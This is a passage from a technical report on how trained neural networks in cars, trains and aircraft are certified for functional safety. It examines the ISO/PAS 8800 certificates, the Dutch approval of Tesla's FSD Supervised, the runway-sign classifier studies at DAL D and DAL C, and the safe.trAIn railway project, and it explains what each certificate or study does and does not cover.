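Even so, docking suits the pattern better than pedestrian braking does. The network estimates physical quantities, so a monitor can check successive positions against the laws of motion and reject an estimate if the satellite seems to jump ten metres between images. In many phases of the approach, the spacecraft can also hold its distance or back away and try again, so a false alarm wastes only fuel and time, while a car that brakes for no reason can cause a collision.

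For the car, insideHPC says only that the Core Demo is "envisioned to support assisted braking systems" and gives no miss rates or stopping distances. The case would need both, as well as a test of whether the other components can find the people the network misses, because this determines whether the car fits the middle role.

In the rail case, the AI's role depends on what happens after it finds an anomaly. If it informs maintenance staff, it provides complementary information, and the existing signalling continues to protect the train. If it can stop the train or keep it running, it intervenes in safety management. The same network would then need evidence on missed anomalies and false alarms, and a safe reaction for when it fails.

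### Scenarios for the tests

The project planned test suites for its final demonstrators, based on scenarios from each operational design domain. exida Development's *Scenarios catalogue and Triggering Condition* (2025) supplies such scenarios for cars, railways and aerospace. Each describes how the intended function should work in a particular situation. The catalogue also covers the triggering conditions that developers look for under ISO 21448.

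For pedestrian braking, one scenario might be a person stepping out from behind a parked van, and a triggering condition might be low sun. Combining 20 scenarios with 10 conditions gives 200 cases, which several teams could use to compare their systems. With a shared list, an assessor can also see which cases a supplier has left out and ask why.

The catalogue can guide the search for failures, but a failure rate would also require the operational profile, which has to come from elsewhere.

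### Who assessed the work

The project planned for certification experts at exida Development to review the solutions internally and for outside experts to assess them independently under contract. The exida experts know the standards well, but the company was also a partner and supplied part of the toolset, so its review can't replace an independent one.

In the report on the period to March 2024, the partners write that the safety life cycle had been "assessed positively by relevant entities in the domain". CORDIS doesn't name these entities or give their criteria. The partners also gave standardization bodies worked examples and learned from them where the standards were heading. This may make AI-FSM easier to align with future standards, but it doesn't mean those bodies have approved it.

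A favourable review of a life cycle means that the reviewers considered its steps suitable, which they could do before anyone had trained a network. To certify a pedestrian braking system, an assessor would have to examine a specific network with its data, monitor, camera and brakes, and decide whether the evidence supports the required integrity level.

Some of the project's publicity blurs this difference. In its announcement, BSC claims that SAFEXPLAIN technology makes AI-based systems "safe by construction, without compromising performance". In *Safexplain*, Caro Roca, Brando Guillaumes and colleagues go further and use the phrase "uniquely certifies solutions" to describe their redundancy software, although software can only produce evidence for a certificate, which an outside party must issue.

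## What has been certified so far, and what do the certificates cover?

Certifiers have issued certificates under ISO/PAS 8800, the car industry's specification for AI safety, since at least August 2025. Those discussed below cover two companies' development processes and a circuit design for secure data transfer. In April 2026, a public authority approved a driving system that Tesla had trained on road data, but the driver remains responsible for correcting the system's mistakes. Researchers in aviation and rail have tried to build a safety case for trained networks themselves, but their projects ended with studies and example safety cases.

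### How to read a certificate

Announcements of certificates often leave out what the certificate covers. A carmaker that wants to buy a certified pedestrian detector can check five things.

| Item | What to check |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Did an independent certifier or a public authority issue it, or did the supplier declare conformity itself? |
| Document | Does the document contain requirements, and did the assessor check all of them? |
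| Object | Does the certificate cover a process, a tool, a chip, a trained network or the whole braking system? |
| Integrity level | Which level did the object reach, and does it apply to random failures, systematic faults or both? |
| Conditions of use | Does the safety manual require daylight, a monitor or an attentive driver? |

Readers can easily mistake what a certificate covers, because one certifier may offer several kinds. For example, SGS (2025) offers product, process and personnel certification for automated driving, so a chip, a company and an engineer could all be "certified".

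TÜV SÜD sells a voluntary certificate to manufacturers who want an assessment before the EU AI Act's mandatory procedure. It confirms that a product meets "some or all" of the Act's general technical requirements. Two products with this certificate may have passed very different checks, so a buyer needs the list of requirements the assessors examined.

### Geely and Dongfeng: certified processes

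SGS-TÜV Saar certified the Chinese carmaker Geely's AI safety process in August 2025, according to SGS's *Geely Auto Secures AI Safety Process Certification under ISO/PAS 8800:2024* (2025). After several audits, SGS-TÜV Saar found that Geely's "newly established" process fully complied with ISO/PAS 8800, which the certifier's experts had helped to write. A year later, TÜV Rheinland (2026) issued its first ISO/PAS 8800 certificate, which covers the management processes of a research and development centre at Dongfeng, another Chinese carmaker.

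In such an audit, assessors can check, for example, whether the company has a procedure for validating datasets and who must approve a retrained network. They don't have to measure how often a particular network misses pedestrians. A team could follow the certified procedure and still collect too few images of wheelchair users.

A process certificate is useful evidence, but engineers have decades of experience with the processes for hand-written software and very little with those for neural networks.

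### What the Synopsys certificate shows about neural networks

*World First* (Suriyanarayanan, 2026) announced in March that Synopsys had received the first product certificate under ISO/PAS 8800, again from SGS-TÜV Saar. Synopsys sells circuit designs that chip makers build into their chips. The certified design implements MACsec, a standard method of protecting Ethernet traffic, such as the data a car's camera sends to its main computer. The sender uses a secret key to calculate a check value for each data packet, and the receiver rejects the packet if the value doesn't match.

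MACsec protects the neural network's input during transmission but does not affect how the network interprets it. If low sun hides a pedestrian in the camera image, MACsec delivers that image unaltered. The certificate therefore provides no evidence about whether a neural network can recognize a pedestrian.

It can still help a developer whose network and monitor receive data over the same connection, where corrupted data could cause errors in both. Synopsys supplies an AI safety analysis, a safety manual, an assurance argument and the assessment report with the design. The developer can use these to analyse common causes of failure, but has to meet the conditions in the manual.

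Synopsys lists the design's integrity level as ASIL B under ISO 26262, the older functional-safety standard, with ASIL D for its protection against systematic faults. A carmaker therefore can't treat it as an ASIL D component without further measures against random hardware failures. Neither level applies to a network that uses the data.

In May, Embedded Computing Design's *Synopsys Achieves First ISO/PAS 8800 Certification for AI-Driven Automotive Systems* (2026) repeated Synopsys's claim that the specification "focuses on verified product behavior, not just development processes". That claim is misleading about ISO/PAS 8800 certificates in general, because Geely's and Dongfeng's cover only processes.

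### Tesla's approval in the Netherlands

The Dutch vehicle authority RDW approved Tesla's FSD Supervised on 10 April 2026. The system takes over many driving tasks while the driver watches the road. Tesla says it trained the system on billions of kilometres of driving (Electrek, 2026), so the system presumably relies heavily on learned components. This is the only case described here in which an authority has allowed such a system onto public roads.

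RDW approved Tesla's FSD under UN Regulation No. 171, which covers driver control assistance systems, with exemptions under Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval rules. heise online's *Tesla's FSD approved in the Netherlands* explains that Article 39 lets a member state approve technology that harmonized rules don't yet cover. Tesla submitted documents on more than 400 requirements.

The approval has narrow conditions:

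- The driver remains responsible and must be able to take over at once.
- Sensors check that the driver's eyes are on the road and that the hands are free to take the wheel.
- If the driver is repeatedly inattentive, the system becomes temporarily unavailable.
- The approval applies to the European software, which RDW says is not comparable with the American version.
- It is valid only in the Netherlands unless other countries accept it or the member states vote to extend it across the EU.

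In June 2026, the Finnish authority Traficom (2026) was still assessing the system's safety, particularly in Finnish conditions.

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports that the authority carried out more than 1,000 test runs of its own, and that testing took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system, and its data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. It compared the test vehicles with recent Teslas without FSD Supervised.

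RDW concluded that the system is at least as safe as other driver assistance systems, "owing to the continuous and strict monitoring of the driver". In April, it had called the system safer than the others. Both times, RDW attributed the system's safety to the monitoring of the driver, so the driver does the job that a technical monitor does in other designs.

The comparison therefore measures the system and the driver together, not how often the network misses a pedestrian. If the people in the test vehicles were more attentive than ordinary customers, the comparison would also favour the system. RDW's explanations include neither an ASIL nor a miss rate, and RDW says it can't publish commercially sensitive information.

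RDW also reports that nearly 40,000 equipped cars drove about 24 million kilometres after the approval "without any relevant incidents". If they averaged 50 km/h, they drove for 480,000 hours. By the 3/*n* rule, that would support an upper limit of about 6 × 10⁻⁶ incidents per hour with 95% confidence, within the range for SIL 1. But the limit would apply to the car and its driver together. It is also uncertain, because RDW doesn't define "relevant" or state how much of the distance the cars drove with the system switched on.

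For now, RDW requires Tesla to report monthly instead of yearly so that it can monitor the system in use. This helps RDW react quickly to incidents, but the reports may not include corrected misses.

### The runway-sign classifier at DAL D

In aviation, researchers at the Technical University of Munich and NASA's Ames Research Center tried to take a network through the existing software standard, DO-178C. Dmitriev, Schumann and Holzapfel, in *Toward Design Assurance of Machine-Learning Airborne Systems*, describe a hypothetical system that recognizes airport signs while an aircraft taxis. They considered three versions, all with the same kind of network:

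| Task | Level |
|---|---|
| Read signs aloud to the pilot | DAL D |
| Warn the pilot and brake if the aircraft is about to pass a safety sign | DAL C |
| Guide an aircraft that taxis by itself | DAL B or A |

For the first version, the developers treated the training images as part of the software's requirements. Reviewers could then check the images for accuracy and compare them with the written requirements, much as they would with an ordinary specification. DAL D doesn't require developers to trace requirements into the code's internal structure, so the unreadable weights caused no conflict at this level.

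The final dataset contained 500 images from a flight simulator, 30% of them reserved for testing, and about 50 real frames from online videos. The network had to find at least 95% of the signs and found more than 99% in the combined tests. Dmitriev and colleagues call this measure precision, but false reports don't lower it because it only counts the share of signs found. They tested for false reports separately, using images of other objects that carry text.

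These numbers illustrate the method but provide little evidence of performance at real airports. Even if the network had made no mistakes on 50 real images with one sign each, we could conclude with 95% confidence only that its success rate was at least about 94%. The team also retrained the network after reviewing its test failures, so the test images influenced the result and an assessor would ask for new test images.

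Dmitriev and colleagues conclude that a developer can meet all the DAL D objectives, but they did not carry out every objective themselves. They ran the network on an ordinary PC and left out the physical camera, the aircraft's computer and the formal safety assessment. They also left out planning, quality assurance and contact with an authority, because they expected conventional methods to work for these.

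### Two networks at DAL C

*Runway Sign Classifier* (Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues, 2023) describes a second version of the system, which adds another network and a monitor. The paper argues that each network then needs to meet only DAL D, although the whole system has to meet DAL C.

The two networks differ by design. One is a YOLOv2 detector with a 19-layer core, built in MATLAB and trained on images from the simulator FlightGear. The other is a Faster R-CNN detector with a 50-layer core, built in Python by a different person and trained on images from X-Plane. The monitor passes on the first network's result only if both networks detect the same kind of sign in roughly the same place. Otherwise, it marks the output as invalid.

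The check is lenient, since the area the two boxes share need only be 32% of the total area they cover. Two boxes of equal size still pass if one is shifted sideways by half its width. The team chose this limit to keep the system available more than 95% of the time, and the paper doesn't calculate how many errors pass the check.

The paper also does not count the signs that both networks got wrong, although the reduction to DAL D depends on such errors being rare. The training images came from different simulators but followed the same list of airports, weather and distances. If the list left out an important condition, neither network would have learned to handle it.

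Requiring the networks to agree is also a problem for a system that is supposed to warn and brake. If only one network recognizes a sign that forbids entry, the monitor withholds the result, and the pilot learns only that the output is invalid.

DAL C adds 23 objectives to those analysed for DAL D. Dmitriev and colleagues give this breakdown:

- They met 14 directly, mostly through reviews and tests of the networks.
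- They covered four that concern the final program by testing the models on a development computer.
- They justified five by the use of two networks and a monitor.

The last group includes the hardest objectives, such as tracing the network's internal design to its requirements and measuring how well tests cover the code. But the detailed list gives the two-network justification for only four of the group's five objectives. The fifth concerns how parts of the program exchange data and control each other. The team considered it achievable by conventional methods but left it out of the study.

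In this work, the researchers concluded from their own analysis that such a system can reach DAL C. Christensen and colleagues cite the work as having reached that level, but the system was hypothetical, so there was no aircraft project for an authority to approve. The researchers left the autonomous version for later work.

### A driverless train in a virtual test field

The German project safe.trAIn, which ran from January 2022 to March 2025, did preparatory work for trains that run without staff on regional lines. It focused on a neural network that detects obstacles on the track. *Assuring Safety of AI-based Systems* (Zeller and Schnitzer, 2025) notes that the railway software standard EN 50716 describes the challenges of AI only in general terms, in an annex. The project therefore had to work out for itself what an assessor might accept.

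The partners started with 22 known weaknesses of AI, such as inaccurate labels, overfitting and poor robustness. For each relevant weakness, engineers break the problem down into concrete goals for the train and set requirements that they can check. They then assign tests or reviews to the right stage of development and collect the results in a safety case. Experts still have to set many of the limits, because it is often unclear how a technical score relates to the safety of the train.

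Developers could test their networks in a virtual test field, a simulated railway with realistic scenes. *Sichere KI am Beispiel fahrerloser Regionalzug (safe.trAln)* describes a platform for this, where they upload a network, run it with standard data and simulated faults, and receive a tamper-proof report. The partners also explored architectures with redundancy, according to safe.trAIn (2025). Besides simulated data, the project used public railway images and real data from a test site, according to Weiß, Drabek and colleagues in *safe.trAIn*.

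Zeller and Schnitzer found suitable methods for many of the weaknesses, but the project could not show that it had dealt with these four:

- Simulated images may differ from real ones in ways that matter to the network.
- The network may fail in rare situations.
- Its uncertainty may be too high or go unnoticed.
- The input may change after the train enters service.

The first gap limits the value of the virtual test field. Another weakness is that what counts as an obstacle can change. The partners considered this irrelevant because people won't evolve during a train's lifetime, but people do adopt new clothing and vehicles. Engineers could treat that as a change in the input, but input change is one of the four problems the project left unresolved.

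Testing companies took part as partners, but they didn't certify a train. TÜV NORD assessed an example safety case that dealt mainly with the AI questions, and TÜV Rheinland also reviewed an example. Fraunhofer IKS's *Safe.trAIn* calls the result a "conceptual assessment". The project also produced two German specifications, one for railway AI terms and one for describing a train's operational design domain. These can save later projects work, as Reinel, Beier and colleagues intended (*Safe.trAIn*, 2025).

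Another German project, AutomatedTrain, has run a driverless train on an open rail network. Global Railway Review's *Siemens Mobility proves fully automated GoA4 train operation* reports that a Siemens train prepared itself and travelled without a driver to demonstrate technical feasibility. According to Digitale Schiene Deutschland, the train carries no passengers and travels at no more than 40 km/h. It also runs under the European Train Control System, so its obstacle detector doesn't have to prevent collisions with other trains.

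The low speed makes detection much easier. If a train brakes at 0.7 m/s², it needs about 90 metres to stop from 40 km/h and almost 800 metres from 120 km/h. A network that can't reliably recognize a person at 800 metres may still be suitable for moving empty trains to a depot.

### The cases compared

In none of the cases in the table has a certifier or authority publicly confirmed a SIL, ASIL or DAL for a trained network.

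| Case | Object | Pattern | Integrity level | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geely | AI safety process | None | None for a product | Several audits | ISO/PAS 8800 process certificate |
| Dongfeng | Management processes | None | None for a product | Assessment of the processes | ISO/PAS 8800 process certificate |
| Synopsys | Circuit design for secure Ethernet | Check value on each data packet | ASIL B; ASIL D for systematic faults | Safety analysis, assurance argument, independent assessment | ISO/PAS 8800 product certificate |
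| Tesla | Driver assistance system | Driver supervises the system, sensors monitor the driver | None published | Authority's tests, 1.8 million km of data, comparison with other Teslas | Provisional approval in the Netherlands |
| Runway signs, first version | One network | Advice to a pilot who can see the signs | DAL D, by the researchers' analysis | Reviews, simulated images, about 50 real images | Case study |
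| Runway signs, second version | Two networks and a monitor | Redundancy with comparison | DAL C, by the researchers' analysis | Model tests, reviews, data traceability | Case study |
| safe.trAIn | Obstacle detection for a driverless train | Redundancy explored | None awarded | Virtual tests, example safety case | Conceptual assessment |

### Statistical tests for machinery

In October 2026, TÜV SÜD and QuantPi, a German company that tests AI systems, announced an agreement on evidence for AI in machines. QuantPi measures how a system behaves in tests and calculates confidence limits for the result. TÜV SÜD can use these results when it assesses whether a machine complies with the law. The companies intend to start with robots and regulated industrial applications.

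The agreement could help manufacturers, who may have thousands of test results without knowing whether an assessor will accept them. QuantPi's chief executive describes it as "formal recognition" of the company's evidence by a notified body for machinery. TÜV SÜD's head of machine safety more cautiously describes a path towards "future certification". Both companies have a commercial interest, since QuantPi sells the tests and TÜV SÜD sells the assessments. Their press release doesn't name any machine that has passed, or specify an acceptable failure rate or a required number of tests.

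The 3/*n* rule still determines how many tests a manufacturer needs. If a person comes near a robot once an hour, the robot's network would have to stop the arm in 300,000 independent tests, without a single failure, to support even the SIL 1 limit. The tests would also have to resemble the ways people approach the robot in the factory.

QuantPi says its platform follows a quality management system "aligned" with ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing laboratories. This doesn't necessarily mean that an accreditation body has confirmed the laboratory's competence, so a manufacturer should ask whether one has.

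The method also works without access to the network's weights or training data, which protects the supplier's secrets and makes a purchased model easier to test. But QuantPi can't tell from the outputs whether the test images, or near copies of them, were also in the training set. If they were, the network could score far better in the test than in the factory, and the confidence limits wouldn't reflect the difference. Somebody with access to the training data has to check for overlap before TÜV SÜD relies on the result.
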